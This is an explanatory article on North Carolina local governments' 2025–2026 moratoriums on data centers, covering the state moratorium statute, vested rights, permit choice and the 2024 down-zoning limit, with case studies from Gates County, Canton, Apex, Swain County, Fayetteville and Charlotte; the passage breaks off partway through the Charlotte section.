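# Local data center moratoriums in North Carolina, 2025 to 2026

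## What state law allows a county or city to pause

Since early 2026, dozens of North Carolina counties, cities and towns have stopped taking applications for new data centers while they study the buildings and write rules for them. Carolina Journal counted more than 30 of these pauses in August 2026, and a count published in November was above 50. Officials in some of the communities told Carolina Public Press that their planning ordinances were inadequate for modern data centers and that they needed time to update them.

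A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store and process data. North Carolina has long had them. The UNC School of Government's *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* mentions mid-sized ones in suburban office parks and on university campuses, and larger ones belonging to Apple, Google and Meta. Streaming, cloud computing and artificial intelligence now drive investment in more and bigger data centers.

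Planners mostly measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Sizes vary widely. A June 1, 2026 presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026) described four projects then in the city's pipeline. The smallest was a 3 MW "edge" site, a small facility placed close to its users, in a building of up to 40,000 square feet. A 12 MW project uptown was a "colocation" center, where the owner rents out space for other companies' computers. The other two were hyperscale data centers, very large facilities, often 100 MW or more, that companies build for cloud computing or AI. One would draw 400 MW and the other between 300 and 500 MW.

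### How a project gets local permission

Zoning divides a city's or county's land into districts. The local development ordinance (often called a unified development ordinance, or UDO) lists the uses each district allows and the standards they must meet. Where a district allows data centers by right, the owner needs only staff-level approvals, such as a site plan and a building permit. Staff check the plans against the written standards, and elected officials do not vote on the project.

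Some uses need a special use permit instead. A board takes evidence at a hearing and weighs it against standards already in the ordinance. Lawyers call this a quasi-judicial decision because the board acts somewhat like a court.

If the district does not allow data centers at all, the owner has to ask for a rezoning. That is a legislative decision, and the elected board has wide discretion to refuse. Conditional zoning is a rezoning that attaches conditions to one project, and the property owner must consent to it.

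North Carolina law defines a "development approval" as an administrative or quasi-judicial approval that an owner needs before starting development. The definition includes building permits and special use permits but not rezonings, which are legislative decisions.

### The moratorium statute, step by step

Section 160D-107 of the state's General Statutes gives counties and cities the power to pause development. Legislators first wrote this power into the zoning laws in 2005, according to a 2023 summary by David Owens of the UNC School of Government. In a 2008 survey by the School, nearly 20 percent of the cities and counties that responded had adopted a pause in the previous three years, typically for about six months. Owens wrote that the use of pauses had declined since then. He linked the decline to a 2011 change in which the North Carolina General Assembly barred local governments from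 pausing residential projects in order to rewrite residential rules. That restriction does not prevent pauses on data centers, because they are not residential.

The current text of the North Carolina General Assembly's *Moratoria* lets a local government adopt a temporary moratorium on "any development approval required by law". It sets no maximum length, but the duration must be reasonable given the conditions that prompted the pause and may not exceed the time necessary to resolve them. Charlotte's June presentation listed 12 other local governments with pauses. Eight had chosen one year, and Durham's pause was the shortest, at 60 days.

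The notice rules also change at 60 days. For a pause of 60 days or less, the board must hold one hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days beforehand. For a pause of 61 days or more, or an extension that brings the total to 61, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Procedure for adopting, amending, or repealing development regulations*, section 160D-601, requires notice in two successive calendar weeks, first published between 10 and 25 days before the hearing. Charlotte wanted 150 days, so its council met on May 11 and scheduled the hearing for May 26 and the vote for June 8. A board may skip the hearing only if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety.

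The ordinance must contain four statements when the board adopts it. Charlotte's staff went through them one at a time:

| Required statement | Charlotte's proposed answer, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The problem, the alternatives to a pause that the board considered, and why they were inadequate | Concerns about environmental effects, energy and water; growth in the number and size of data centers; limited legal authority under a 2024 state law, and a need to review performance standards |
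| The approvals that the pause covers, and how pausing them helps | Applications for new telecommunications and data storage facilities; time for research on their effects |
| An end date, and why that duration is reasonably necessary | November 5, or the adoption of specific standards if that came sooner; time to research solutions and consult the public |
| The actions planned during the pause, with a schedule | Independent research by an environmental consultant; recommendations from a team drawn from several departments; consultation with the council and residents |

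For the first item, staff listed problems and a legal constraint but did not say which other courses of action the city had considered and rejected. The slides are only a summary, and the ordinance itself must satisfy the statute. Still, a hurried board could miss the requirement to describe alternatives more easily than any other.

Next come the exemptions. Absent an imminent threat to public health or safety, a pause does not reach:

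- a project with a valid building permit outstanding
- a project whose special use permit application the government has accepted as complete
- development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, meaning a plan for a particular property whose approval locks in the rules for a period of years
- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval
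- subdivision plats that the government accepted for review before it called the hearing on the pause

Owens applied the same cutoff, the call for the hearing, to special use permit applications. The statute does not define "call", but he thought it was probably when the board authorizes staff to advertise the hearing, so a developer who hears about a coming pause may have very little time to file.

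Staff stop work on other complete applications during the pause, and when processing resumes the applicant may choose between the old rules and the new ones. Charlotte's slides listed every project with a complete application for a development approval as exempt under state law. The statute exempts only complete special use permit applications and the subdivision plats, so a complete site plan application would have to wait. Owens cited a 2022 state appellate decision, *Ashe County v. Ashe County Planning Board*, for the point that an application still incomplete when the pause begins gets no choice of rules.

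A board can exempt more from a moratorium than the law requires. Charlotte's staff proposed exempting facilities that mainly support the internal operations of a business, hospital or government agency, unless they offer data processing to outside users as a primary service.

Renewing a pause is harder than adopting one. The local government must have taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance, and new facts and conditions must warrant more time. The renewal ordinance must repeat the four statements and identify those new facts and conditions. On paper, a board that paused applications and then did little cannot lawfully extend the pause. Charlotte had to meet these requirements when it extended its pause to October 2027.

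Anyone aggrieved by a pause may ask a court to block its enforcement. Trial and appellate courts must give these cases priority, and the local government must prove that its board followed the required procedure. The UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button* describes this burden more broadly, as showing compliance with the statutory requirements for moratoria. The difference could matter if a board held its hearing on time but gave weak reasons for the pause's length.

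An owner might also argue that a pause takes private property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids, but this argument rarely works. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the US Supreme Court considered two moratoria that together stopped development near Lake Tahoe for 32 months. It refused to treat every temporary moratorium as a taking and held that courts should weigh the economic effect on the owner, the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. A 12-month data center pause would exceed a year only if it were extended.

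### Vested rights and permit choice

The exemptions build on two older protections for property owners, both described in Lovelady (2024), *Limits on “Down-Zoning”*. A vested right lets an owner finish a project under an approved permit even if the local government changes the rules after issuing it. Permit choice lets an applicant choose which version of the rules applies if they change before the permit is decided.

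Vested rights under section 160D-108 can expire. A local development permit generally expires one year after issuance unless work has substantially begun, though building permits have a shorter limit. Once the right exists, it lapses on an unfinished project if the owner voluntarily stops work for 24 consecutive months, not counting time during litigation over the project. Site-specific vesting plans last longer. In 2026 the North Carolina General Assembly raised their standard term from two years to five and let local governments grant up to eight. *North Carolina Land Use Client Alert* (Brown, 2026) dates the enactment to August 11. Charlotte's two hyperscale projects already had this kind of protection because the council had approved conditional zoning plans for them in 2023 and 2025, so staff classed both as exempt from the pause.

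Before July 2026, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Permit Choice* (section 143-755) covered administrative and quasi-judicial permits, from site plans and special use permits to driveway permits, but not rezoning applications. An applicant could lose the choice by putting an application on hold for six months or by ignoring staff's questions for that long.

The 2026 state budget act extended permit choice to rezoning applications, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina’s 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use* notes that this includes conditional rezonings. Parker Poe's *Key Changes to North Carolina's Land Use and Development Laws* (2026) points out that the choice now begins earlier in the approval process, which could significantly change the rules that apply to a project. A developer who files for a rezoning before a county finishes its data center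 standards can ask the board to judge the request under the old rules. The board can still deny the request, because permit choice determines which rules apply and doesn't create a right to a rezoning.

The same act lengthened the time for challenging the text of a development regulation, or defects in how a board adopted it, from one year to three. It also requires courts to award attorneys' fees against a city or county that violates permit choice or vested rights. The three-year window probably covers moratoriums too, judging by the wording of section 160D-107, which describes a moratorium as something a board imposes through a "development regulation".

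### The 2024 limit on down-zoning

Down-zoning ordinarily means moving a property into a less intense district, for example from industrial to residential. National Law Review reports that since 2019, North Carolina had barred neighbors from having someone else's land down-zoned without the owner's written permission. Local governments could still down-zone land themselves.

That freedom ended on December 11, 2024, when Republican legislators enacted Senate Bill 382 over Governor Roy Cooper's veto. The bill provided disaster relief after Hurricane Helene and also took powers away from incoming Democratic officials. WFAE's *Charlotte, other cities grapple with land use regulation changes in disaster relief* (2025) called its zoning provision "little-noticed". The provision rewrote section 160D-601(d) so that nobody, including local governments, may initiate, enact or enforce a down-zoning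 without the written consent of every owner whose property it affects. It also retroactively voided down-zonings that local boards had adopted without that consent since June 14, 2024.

The definition is much wider than the ordinary meaning. A zoning amendment counts as a down-zoning if it does any one of these things:

- decreases the density of development that the land could previously have
- reduces the permitted uses of the land to fewer than it had before
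- creates any type of nonconformity outside residential districts

A nonconformity is a lot, building or use that was lawful when it began but does not meet a newer rule. Ordinances usually let nonconformities continue, which had been the standard way to tighten rules without punishing existing owners. The 2024 law ended that approach for commercial and industrial land. *Twilight Zone? (2026)*, in the Wake Forest Law Review, uses data centers as its example: where a zone now permits them, a local government may not bar future ones while exempting existing ones unless all the affected owners agree in writing.

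Opinion on the change is split, and Carolina Journal has published both sides. A supporter cited Nags Head, which responded to a workforce housing proposal by banning multifamily buildings from the only district that had allowed them. The supporter expected most routine zoning to continue, as it had under comparable laws in Arizona, Florida and Oregon. A critic, writing more than a year after the law took effect, argued that it does more than curb abuse and burdens smaller municipalities most. The critic's argument is stronger for data centers, because Nags Head was reacting to one unwelcome application, while most places now pausing data centers had never written a rule about them. None of the 12 other governments on Charlotte's list defined data centers in its ordinance before its pause.

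Through August 2026, legislators had made exceptions for individual places but no statewide change. *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* (Joyce, Lovelady and Morris, 2026) lists a dozen local bills from 2025 that would have undone the limit for particular communities, along with three statewide bills. It reports one success, which allowed the town of Mills River to adopt its new development ordinance. In the summer of 2026 the legislature added an exemption for the Harnett Regional Jetport, according to *Legislative Bulletin, July 3, 2026* (2026) from the League of Municipalities (NCLM), which lobbies for cities and towns. A bill to restore the power in Charlotte and the rest of Mecklenburg County went to a Senate committee on April 27 (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026).

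This helps explain why local attorneys steer boards toward a pause rather than a ban. Removing data centers from the uses allowed in an industrial district reduces its permitted uses, so every owner in the district would have to consent in writing. Lovelady considered such consent nearly impossible to get across a whole jurisdiction, and without it the ban is void. A pause has its own statute and end date, and it removes no permitted uses. Joyce and colleagues add a technical reason for choosing a pause. The down-zoning limit applies to amendments of zoning regulations, which state law defines as those authorized by Article 7 of the land use chapter, while the moratorium power is in Article 1. Courts may still disagree, since Eco TIP (2026), a developer suing Chatham County over its pause, invokes the down-zoning limit in its complaint.

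A pause gives a board no new power. At Charlotte's May hearing, opponents argued that the 2024 law would stop the city from changing by-right classifications anyway. They were right about outright removal of the use, but how the law applies to standards is open to argument. Lovelady left open whether wider setbacks and buffers decrease density, and whether moving a use from "by right" to "by special use permit" reduces the permitted uses. He also thought ordinance amendments for new kinds of land use would likely count as down-zonings, because they commonly restrict uses and add standards.

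### Three parcels under a 12-month pause

Suppose a county adopts a valid 12-month pause on data centers starting January 1, 2027, and the law remains as it was in August 2026. Three properties in the county are possible data center sites.

**Oak Farm** is in an agricultural district that does not allow data centers, so its owner needs a rezoning. The county declines to process one during 2027. The statute covers "development approvals", and a rezoning is not one, but this hardly matters because the board could deny the request anyway. Charlotte's staff treated a pending rezoning for the 3 MW edge site as paused without addressing the distinction. After the year ends, the board can refuse the rezoning or approve it through conditional zoning, with limits on noise or water use that the owner accepts. The down-zoning rule does not prevent a refusal, since the owner loses no permitted use when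 data centers stay barred from a district that never allowed them. If the owner applied for the rezoning before the county changed its standards, permit choice lets the owner hold the county to the earlier standards, but the board may still refuse.

**Mill Street** is vacant industrial land where data centers are a by-right use, and the owner has filed nothing. The pause has its greatest effect here while it lasts, because the owner has no vested right or pending application and so cannot get a site plan or building permit for a data center in 2027. It has much less effect afterward, because the board cannot strike data centers from the district's list of uses without the written consent of every owner in the district. The board can try new standards, and Lovelady thought that some might survive on vacant land because there is no building for them to make nonconforming. A setback so deep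 that it shrinks the buildable area could still fail as a cut in density. Rules outside the zoning ordinance carry less legal risk, since Joyce and colleagues concluded that an amendment to a subdivision ordinance could not be a down-zoning.

If the pause at Mill Street expires on December 31 before the county has adopted its new standards, the owner can file a site plan on the next working day and choose the old rules, even if the board passes new ones in February. If the owner had filed a complete site plan in December 2026, the plan would have been on hold for a year, and the owner would then have had the same choice. A board in this position has a strong reason to finish its standards early, or to do enough documented work to justify an extension.

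**Depot Road** already has a valid building permit for a data center, so the pause does not apply to it and construction can proceed throughout 2027. Under section 160D-1111, the permit expires six months after issuance if work has not begun. The board can do nothing to this project during the pause unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. Charlotte's staff said a government would have to show such a threat with factual evidence. After the pause, the board cannot apply its new standards to the permitted building. A later expansion would need its own permits and could come under the new rules, to the extent those rules are valid. Because the building is outside a residential district, a zoning amendment that made the finished building nonconforming would be a down-zoning, and the county would need the owner's written consent.

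## The first pauses, from rural counties to the Triangle, December 2025 to May 2026

### The cryptocurrency pauses of 2023

Counties in North Carolina's western mountains had already used the moratorium statute on computing facilities in 2023. They were concerned about cryptocurrency mining, in which large banks of computers run calculations around the clock to earn digital currency. Residents of Cherokee County, near the state's western tip, compared the sound of one mine to "a jet that never leaves", according to Smoky Mountain News' *A hard no to high-tech*. They also complained that it used a lot of power and brought few lasting jobs.

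The pauses had mixed results. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker that runs to the end of April, has this record for four counties:

| County | Pause | What came after |
|---|---|---|
| Henderson | 60 days from May 1, 2023 | Crypto mining now needs a special use permit and must meet standards for setbacks, noise and operation |
| Buncombe | One year from May 2, 2023, extended to April 30, 2025 | Planners proposed amendments for crypto mining and for data centers |
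| Madison | 12 months from June 13, 2023 | The pause ran out, and the county's published list of ordinances had no replacement in April 2026 |
| Cherokee | One year from October 2, 2023, on a range of "high-impact" facilities | The pause ran out with no replacement |

Early in 2026, Cherokee County commissioner Ben Adams asked the board of commissioners to renew its lapsed pause and extend it to AI data centers. The board did not act, and Adams turned to the planning board to develop an ordinance instead. Meanwhile, a crypto mine in Marble, in the same county, has switched to AI work.

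Haywood County, west of Asheville, adopted rules without first passing a moratorium. On November 1, 2023, its commissioners added strict separation, setback, buffer and screening requirements to the county's high-impact development ordinance. Two weeks later, the town of Waynesville banned crypto mining in every zoning district and confined data centers to commercial and industrial ones. The legislature limited down-zoning a year later, so a town that tried Waynesville's approach today would probably need the consent of many landowners.

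### Gates County's ordinance, clause by clause

Gates County, on the Virginia border in the northeast, adopted its pause in December 2025 after staff heard that developers were exploring that part of the state. Its ordinance, *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers*, is short, and later ordinances closely resemble it.

It opens with findings, which supply the first of the four statements the statute requires. The problems listed are high energy use, noise from cooling systems and backup generators, water use, hazardous materials and electronic waste, and a poor fit with rural and farm land. The board considered two alternatives to a pause: relying on existing permits and making "on-the-spot zoning amendments". It rejected both because they lacked specific standards for noise, utility capacity and setbacks. This account is thin, but it names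 alternatives and a reason for rejecting them, which Charlotte's slides did not.

Section 1 bars the county for one year from accepting, processing or approving applications for special use permits, conditional use permits, rezonings, building permits and any other development approval required by law. It allows interior renovations that add no capacity and don't affect noise or the building's outside appearance. Including rezonings goes beyond the statute's wording but makes little practical difference.

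The same section covers new and expanded data centers, crypto mines and any "other high-impact data processing facility". The ordinance defines none of these terms and sets no minimum size. If a bank or hospital wanted to enlarge its server room, county staff would have to decide whether the pause applied.

Section 2 applies the pause to all land outside the county's towns. It exempts one- and two-family homes and any project that already has a valid approval. It does not mention complete special use permit applications, but the statute protects them.

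Section 3 is the work plan, and any later extension would depend on whether the county had carried it out. Staff would study effects with utilities and the UNC School of Government in months 1 to 4, then draft standards in months 4 to 6. Workshops and planning board meetings would fill months 6 to 10, and the last two months would be for a recommendation, hearings and a possible vote.

Section 4 sets the dates, which are blank in the copy on the county's website. In a single sentence, it calls the length of the pause "reasonably necessary" but gives no reason. The work plan comes closest to explaining the length. Section 5 keeps the rest of the ordinance in effect if a court strikes down part of it.

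Boone's ordinance, three months later, has the same sentence about duration as Gates County's and nearly the same finding about needing time to study and draft rules. Swain County's has the same exception for interior renovations. Either these boards borrowed from Gates or all three worked from a common model. Borrowing makes sense for a county with a small planning staff, but the statute ties the length of a pause to the specific conditions behind it, and a stock sentence is weak evidence of those conditions.

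### Clay County's ban

Clay County, which borders Cherokee, banned commercial data centers outright on January 8, 2026, rather than pausing them. The vote was unanimous, and the planning board supported it. Long wrote in *Board takes step to prohibit these kinds of commercial projects* that Clay was believed to be the first county in the state to do this. A speaker at the hearing thanked the commissioners for banning crypto mining in 2022.

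The ban covers any privately run facility with a peak demand of 2 MW or more, a threshold below even the 3 MW edge site in Charlotte's pipeline. It exempts government facilities that serve public purposes and a business's own internal computing. It does not apply in the town of Hayesville or on the surrounding land under the town's planning control, though the town may adopt it. An owner can get a variance only in "extraordinary circumstances", after a hearing, and must show a unique hardship that the owner did not create.

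Under the ordinance, no zoning district, "current or future", may allow these data centers. The ordinance cites section 160D-701, part of the zoning article, as its authority. An owner who could have built a data center before January 8 might therefore argue in court that the down-zoning limit applied and that the county needed written consent. The county's best answer may be that it did not amend any existing zoning rule.

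### Thirteen pauses by early May

Most boards that followed chose a temporary pause, and the table covers thirteen of them. Chatham County (2026), Orange County (2026) and Town of Boone's *Town Council Special Meeting* (2026) are local governments' own records. The entries for Kings Mountain, Brevard, Wendell and Rowan County come mainly from *North Carolina Moratoria*, and the others mostly from local reporting.

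| Place | Adopted | Length | Vote | What prompted it | Project pending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County | December 2025 | 1 year | Approved | Developers exploring the area | None named |
| Chatham County | February 11 | 12 months | Approved | Interest in an industrial site at Moncure | Yes, a 750 MW plan |
| Canton | February 11 | 12 months | Unanimous | Inquiries about a closed paper mill | No application |
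| Kings Mountain | February 24 | 182 days | 5–2 | Numerous inquiries from developers | None named |
| Brevard | March 16 | 90 days | Approved | Past inquiries | No |
| Boone | March 23 | 1 year | 5–0 | Public concern, Canton's example | None named |
| Wendell | April 13 | To December 31 | Approved | No definition in the town's code | No |
| Apex | April 14 | 12 months | Unanimous | A 190-acre proposal | Withdrawn before the vote |
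| Clyde | April 16 | 12 months | Approved | Concern across the region | No, and no inquiries |
| Rowan County | April 20 | 1 year | Unanimous | Opposition to a 400-acre project | Yes, but exempt |
| Orange County | April 21 | 1 year | 6–0 | Commissioners' request for a study | None named |
| Swain County | April 21 | 12 months | Unanimous | Public concern, Canton's example | None named |
| Harnett County | May 4 | 1 year | Unanimous | No standards in the county's code | No application |

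Brevard's start date is the least certain. The city manager gave a July end date, but 90 days from March 16 would have ended in mid-June, so the pause may have started later than the table shows.

In eleven of the thirteen places, nobody had publicly named an active project when the board voted. Because of the statute's exemptions, a moratorium is more effective when a board adopts it early. Rowan County waited until residents were protesting a particular development, which its pause does not cover. A developer in Chatham County has sued, claiming that its plan is exempt.

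The usual length was one year, but several speakers in Clyde wanted longer. Frank Lay, the town's mayor pro tem and an attorney, told them that a year is "sort of the outside limit" when the purpose is research, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*. The statute sets no such number. On May 4, commissioners in Northampton County, in the northeast, considered a 12-month draft but voted unanimously for 32 months (Atwater, 2026). Residents there had complained for years that the county did not keep them informed about industrial projects and incentive deals. A pause of that length would be harder to defend than Clyde's, because the county must show that the problem takes 32 months to resolve.

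Other counties wanted data centers. Richmond County, for example, used incentives to attract a $10 billion Amazon investment near Rockingham, Axios reported.

### Canton and its paper mill

The Pactiv Evergreen paper mill in Canton, in Haywood County, closed, leaving a 185-acre site that a private owner, Eric Spirtas, is redeveloping. The site suits a data center unusually well because it has gas lines, fast internet, large water and sewer capacity, heavy electrical equipment and a nearby interstate highway.

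The opposition began when Tom Tomaka, a retired IBM employee who lives in the county, heard a rumor from a Duke Energy employee at a social event that someone was planning a data center for the site. By December 2025 Tomaka was discussing it with a small group of residents. According to the text of the town's moratorium, Canton had received inquiries about large computing operations but no formal application.

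The town held its hearing on February 11 in a temporary building that could legally hold 49 people. More than 100 others lined up outside, and the fire and police chiefs let speakers in as people left. Nearly four dozen people spoke over two hours. Randall Barnes of Waynesville estimated that even a 100 MW data center would employ only about 45 people, and argued that data centers raise household power bills while receiving generous tax exemptions.

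Only two speakers really opposed the pause. Jared Black, a union electrician who works at Facebook's data center in Forest City, disputed the claim about jobs and said the parking lot there is "pretty full" in the morning. His mother, Robin, an accountant in Canton, said the mill had been a huge water customer and the town had recently raised water and sewer rates substantially. A data center might have helped pay for the water system, she said, and decades of pollution had made the site a poor place for houses. Barnes's figure and Jared Black's remark about the parking lot are both weak evidence about what a data center would do in Canton, and nobody at the hearing had a specific proposal to compare them with.

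Mayor Zeb Smathers acknowledged that data centers could enlarge the tax base but called them dangerous and unpredictable. The board approved the pause unanimously. Spirtas said afterward that talks with possible users were at an early stage and that it would be premature to discuss any specific use.

Two weeks after Canton's vote, Boone's mayor, Dalton George, cited it when asking his town's council for a pause. An official from Clyde, just downriver from Canton, attended the Canton hearing and said that Clyde would consider a pause too.

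### Kings Mountain, Boone and Watauga County

Kings Mountain, west of Charlotte, had the only recorded split vote among the thirteen. Its 2021 development ordinance did not define data centers or set standards for noise, lighting, utility use or on-site power generation. The city set its moratorium at 182 days and scheduled five planning board meetings before a public hearing on August 25. A later section covers how the pauses in Kings Mountain, Brevard and Gates County ended.

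In Boone, a university town in the northwest mountains, town attorney Allison Meade told the council at the February 25 meeting that data centers already counted as manufacturing, a permitted use in the M-1 industrial district. Staff could not propose removing them, because that would be down-zoning, but the town could add standards. Nearly 100 residents came to the March 23 meeting in support of the pause. According to WataugaOnline's *Boone Town Council Passes One-Year Data Center Moratorium 5-0* (2026), George said the pause would give the town time to develop regulations and prohibitions that would keep data centers out. On Meade's reading, the town can write the regulations but cannot prohibit data centers in M-1. WFAE's *Boone approves data center development moratorium* (2026) quotes the mayor describing a milder aim, "trying to get ahead of it".

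Commissioners in Watauga County, which surrounds Boone, scheduled an April hearing on a one-year pause, and the planning director told them that the county lacked the power capacity for a large data center. Blue Ridge Public Radio listed Watauga on April 10 among the places that had already passed a pause, but the county did not hold its hearing until April 21, so the station probably confused the county with the town of Boone. As of April 30, *North Carolina Moratoria* had still not confirmed a vote, so Watauga is not in the table.

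### Apex and the rest of the Triangle

The pauses reached the Triangle, the region around Raleigh, Durham and Chapel Hill, in February, when Chatham County voted to adopt one. The county's pause covers data centers, data processing and crypto mining. It ends on February 11, 2027, or when new zoning rules take effect, whichever is sooner.

The dispute in Apex, southwest of Raleigh, was over a large proposed project, the New Hill Digital Campus. Natelli Investments, a Maryland developer, wanted to build it on a 190-acre farm next to the Shearon Harris nuclear plant. The land was outside the town limits and zoned for homes. Natelli needed Apex to annex it, rezone it and change the town's ordinance to allow data centers. The council had discretion over each decision, so it could have stopped the project without a moratorium.

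More than 5,000 people signed an online petition against the campus. Residents worried about noise, energy and water, and later about the strain on fire and police services. Natelli then withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications while the town was still debating its ordinance. In INDY Week, Wiskirchen quoted Terry Mahaffey, the town's mayor pro tem, as saying, "The project will not be moving forward. It's over." Natelli, however, said it would decide what to do if Apex eventually allowed data centers.

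Mahaffey promised a motion for a one-year pause, and the council unanimously adopted the pause on April 14. It prevents Natelli or anyone else from filing a new application while the town decides what its ordinance should allow, but it did not defeat the New Hill project.

Nearby governments acted with much less at stake. Orange County had no large data centers, and its attorney, John Roberts, said that lack of water limited where anyone could build one. He was more concerned that the county's code did not mention data centers, which would make it hard for staff to know what standards to apply to an application. WFAE's *Orange County passes one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that every member of the public who spoke supported the pause, including a farmer north of Hillsborough who described crops failing in a severe drought.

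Hillsborough, the county seat, adopted its own two-month pause by early June. It had received no requests for data centers, and its mayor told Carolina Public Press that nobody spoke at the hearing.

Harnett County, south of Raleigh, had even less legal need for a pause. In *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers* (Weaver, 2026), the county manager explains that any data center would already need conditional zoning, which the elected board can refuse. Planning staff had no application, although State Senator Jim Burgin said at least one developer was seriously considering the county. Dozens of residents spoke on May 4, and none opposed the pause. The pause mainly gave Harnett time to write standards before it had to judge a real project.

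Not every local government in the region adopted a pause. In late May, Cary's council voted to have staff draft a proposal and timeline but did not adopt a pause. Public Radio East's *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) listed the city of Raleigh and Johnston, Person and Franklin counties as still without pauses in August.

### Swain County and its resident committees

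About 140 people came to a public hearing on March 31 in Swain County, a rural mountain county that includes part of the Qualla Boundary, the land of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians. Smoky Mountain News' *Swain public hearing brings moratorium support, data center opposition* puts the same share of Wake County's population at 12,900 people.

No company was ready to build, but accounts differ on how close any developer was. WFAE's *Swain County joins the list of WNC communities considering a temporary ban* (2026) reports that commissioners told the crowd a recent email from Paces Technologies asking about county zoning had alarmed them. Smoky Mountain News found no communication in the public record from a corporate owner of data centers. Both accounts could be true if Paces was asking for someone else.

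More than 30 people spoke over almost two hours. One described hearing the Marble data center in neighboring Cherokee County from a relative's home miles away. Celia Baker, who had worked in data security and information technology for over 30 years, said that developers look for poor rural counties with plentiful natural resources. The only opponent was W. Kent Maxey, a former candidate for town office, who asked whether the county was about to reject something it did not fully understand. Some of the audience shouted him down. Many in the room wanted a permanent ban, and his question was a fair one to put to them, but a year of study was a reasonable answer to it.

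The draft ordinance had no role for residents beyond comments and workshops. Fred Crawford proposed a citizens' committee to write the rules and bring them to the board, and Anne Herzog and others took up the idea. When the commissioners unanimously adopted the pause on April 21, they also voted to create two resident committees to guide the research and drafting.

Those committees had unusual freedom because Swain has no zoning outside Bryson City. Its pause therefore covers building permits, environmental health permits and any other approval the law requires. The lack of zoning also changes the legal risk. Smoky Mountain News concluded that the down-zoning limit would not apply to a county without zoning, which fits the School of Government's reading that the limit covers only amendments to zoning regulations. Swain may be able to adopt a strict countywide ordinance that Boone could not.

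Levin (2026) reports in *Swain commissioners discuss regulation and transparency* that the county board voted unanimously on November 17, before the original year was up, to extend both the pause and the committee to December 21, 2027. The pause will last 20 months in all. The committee will meet monthly instead of every two weeks. The extension must meet the statute's stricter test for renewals.

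The November discussion showed some of the difficulties in drafting. The county groups data centers with other "high-impact" facilities, and Commissioner Tanner Lawson asked whether limits on that group would also restrict schools. Baker, now a committee member, replied that the draft would contain exclusions. Another commissioner, David Loftis, asked why Duke Energy could build transmission lines during the pause. Baker explained that the state regulates Duke as a utility and that the county could not block a substation Duke needed, a protection that data centers buying Duke's power do not have.

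### Fayetteville puts off a decision

Fayetteville, in Cumberland County, had more developer interest than most places that adopted pauses, but its council declined to adopt one. Several developers contacted the city in late summer 2025. Staff told them they could apply right away or wait for an ordinance, and they chose to wait. A working group of city departments and the local utility helped prepare draft rules, which went to the Planning Commission in October 2025 and again in February 2026, according to CityView's *Fayetteville council clashes over who should shape city's data center rules* (2026). *Fayetteville divided as data center debate intensifies* (Lopez, 2026) describes a proposed $6.4 billion data center on 50 acres along Dunn Road.

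On April 13, staff asked the council to send the draft to a public hearing. Senior planner Demetrios Moutos called the problem "a simple code gap" because the city's ordinance did not clearly define data centers. The draft would add rules on noise, buffers and distance from neighborhoods. The council voted 5–4 to stop work on the draft and hear a presentation about a moratorium first.

Councilmember Shaun McMillan, who made the motion, wanted time to consult experts and study the power grid, water supplies and customers' bills. Deno Hondros wanted the city to adopt basic protections immediately and study a moratorium. Stephon Ferguson supported looking into a pause but complained that many opponents were one-sided, and said that 99.7 percent of the state's municipalities had not adopted one. That figure was slightly too high, and it is little help in deciding whether a city with several interested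 developers should have a pause.

Hondros had a strong legal argument. CityView (2026) reported that without written standards, the city manager would decide how to treat an application, and that decision could be appealed. Permit choice would let a developer who filed early hold the city to a code with no standards for data centers.

Two weeks later McMillan asked the council to have staff prepare a moratorium. An assistant city attorney said it would need a public hearing before the Planning Commission and another before the council. City Attorney Lachelle Pulliam said a moratorium was "the only way to pause data center development". Cardinal & Pine's opinion column *Why Fayetteville passed on a data center moratorium* (2026) treated her remark as decisive. On April 27 the council instead voted 6–3 to wait 120 days before considering a moratorium. McMillan, Lynne Greene and Antonio Jones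 voted no, and people in the audience chanted "shame".

Mayor Mitch Colvin, who voted for the delay, wanted a debate based on facts and not on "talking points that apply regardless of where they go". CityView (2026) reported that staff would use the four months to prepare a moratorium, watch what other cities did and gather information on water, electricity, noise and air pollution. Greene, who was on the losing side, also said that the city should not reject every data center. The vote left Fayetteville without a pause or rules, so the city was relying mainly on developers, who still seemed willing to wait.

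Cumberland County was considering a pause at the same time. Three commissioners had said after a public hearing that they would vote for one, CityView reported, and the board set another hearing for May 18.

On June 8, opponents rallied outside City Hall, and CityView (2026) described a packed chamber where council members still disagreed about the purpose of the city's 120-day delay. By August the council had resumed writing rules. At an August 10 hearing on a draft ordinance, a police officer removed a man who had shouted and played what he said was a recording of data center noise. CityView (2026) reported a motion to revise the draft and consider it by the end of October.

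## Charlotte's five-month pause and its extension to October 2027

### From a tied vote to a unanimous one

Charlotte, the state's largest city, was at first about as divided as Fayetteville. In late April 2026, council member Dimple Ajmera moved to schedule a public hearing on data centers, which the council had to hold before it could vote on a pause. The council split 5–5 with one member absent, and Mayor Vi Lyles broke the tie by voting no. Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor’s Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium* quotes her as unwilling to discuss data centers "without having some research".

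The members who voted no said they might support a pause later. Ed Driggs complained that the council didn't know which projects were being planned. Kimberly Owens worried about the message a moratorium would send, and thought that pushing data centers elsewhere might be riskier for residents than placing them well.

Other council members were impatient. LaWana Mayfield had brought up data centers in 2023, and JD Mazuera Arias had asked the city attorney about them as soon as he took office in December 2025. Mazuera Arias represents the part of east Charlotte where American Tower, a telecommunications company, wants to build the 3 MW edge site on Hood Road. The land is zoned for houses, so the company needs a rezoning. By May 8 a petition against the project had nearly 5,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026).

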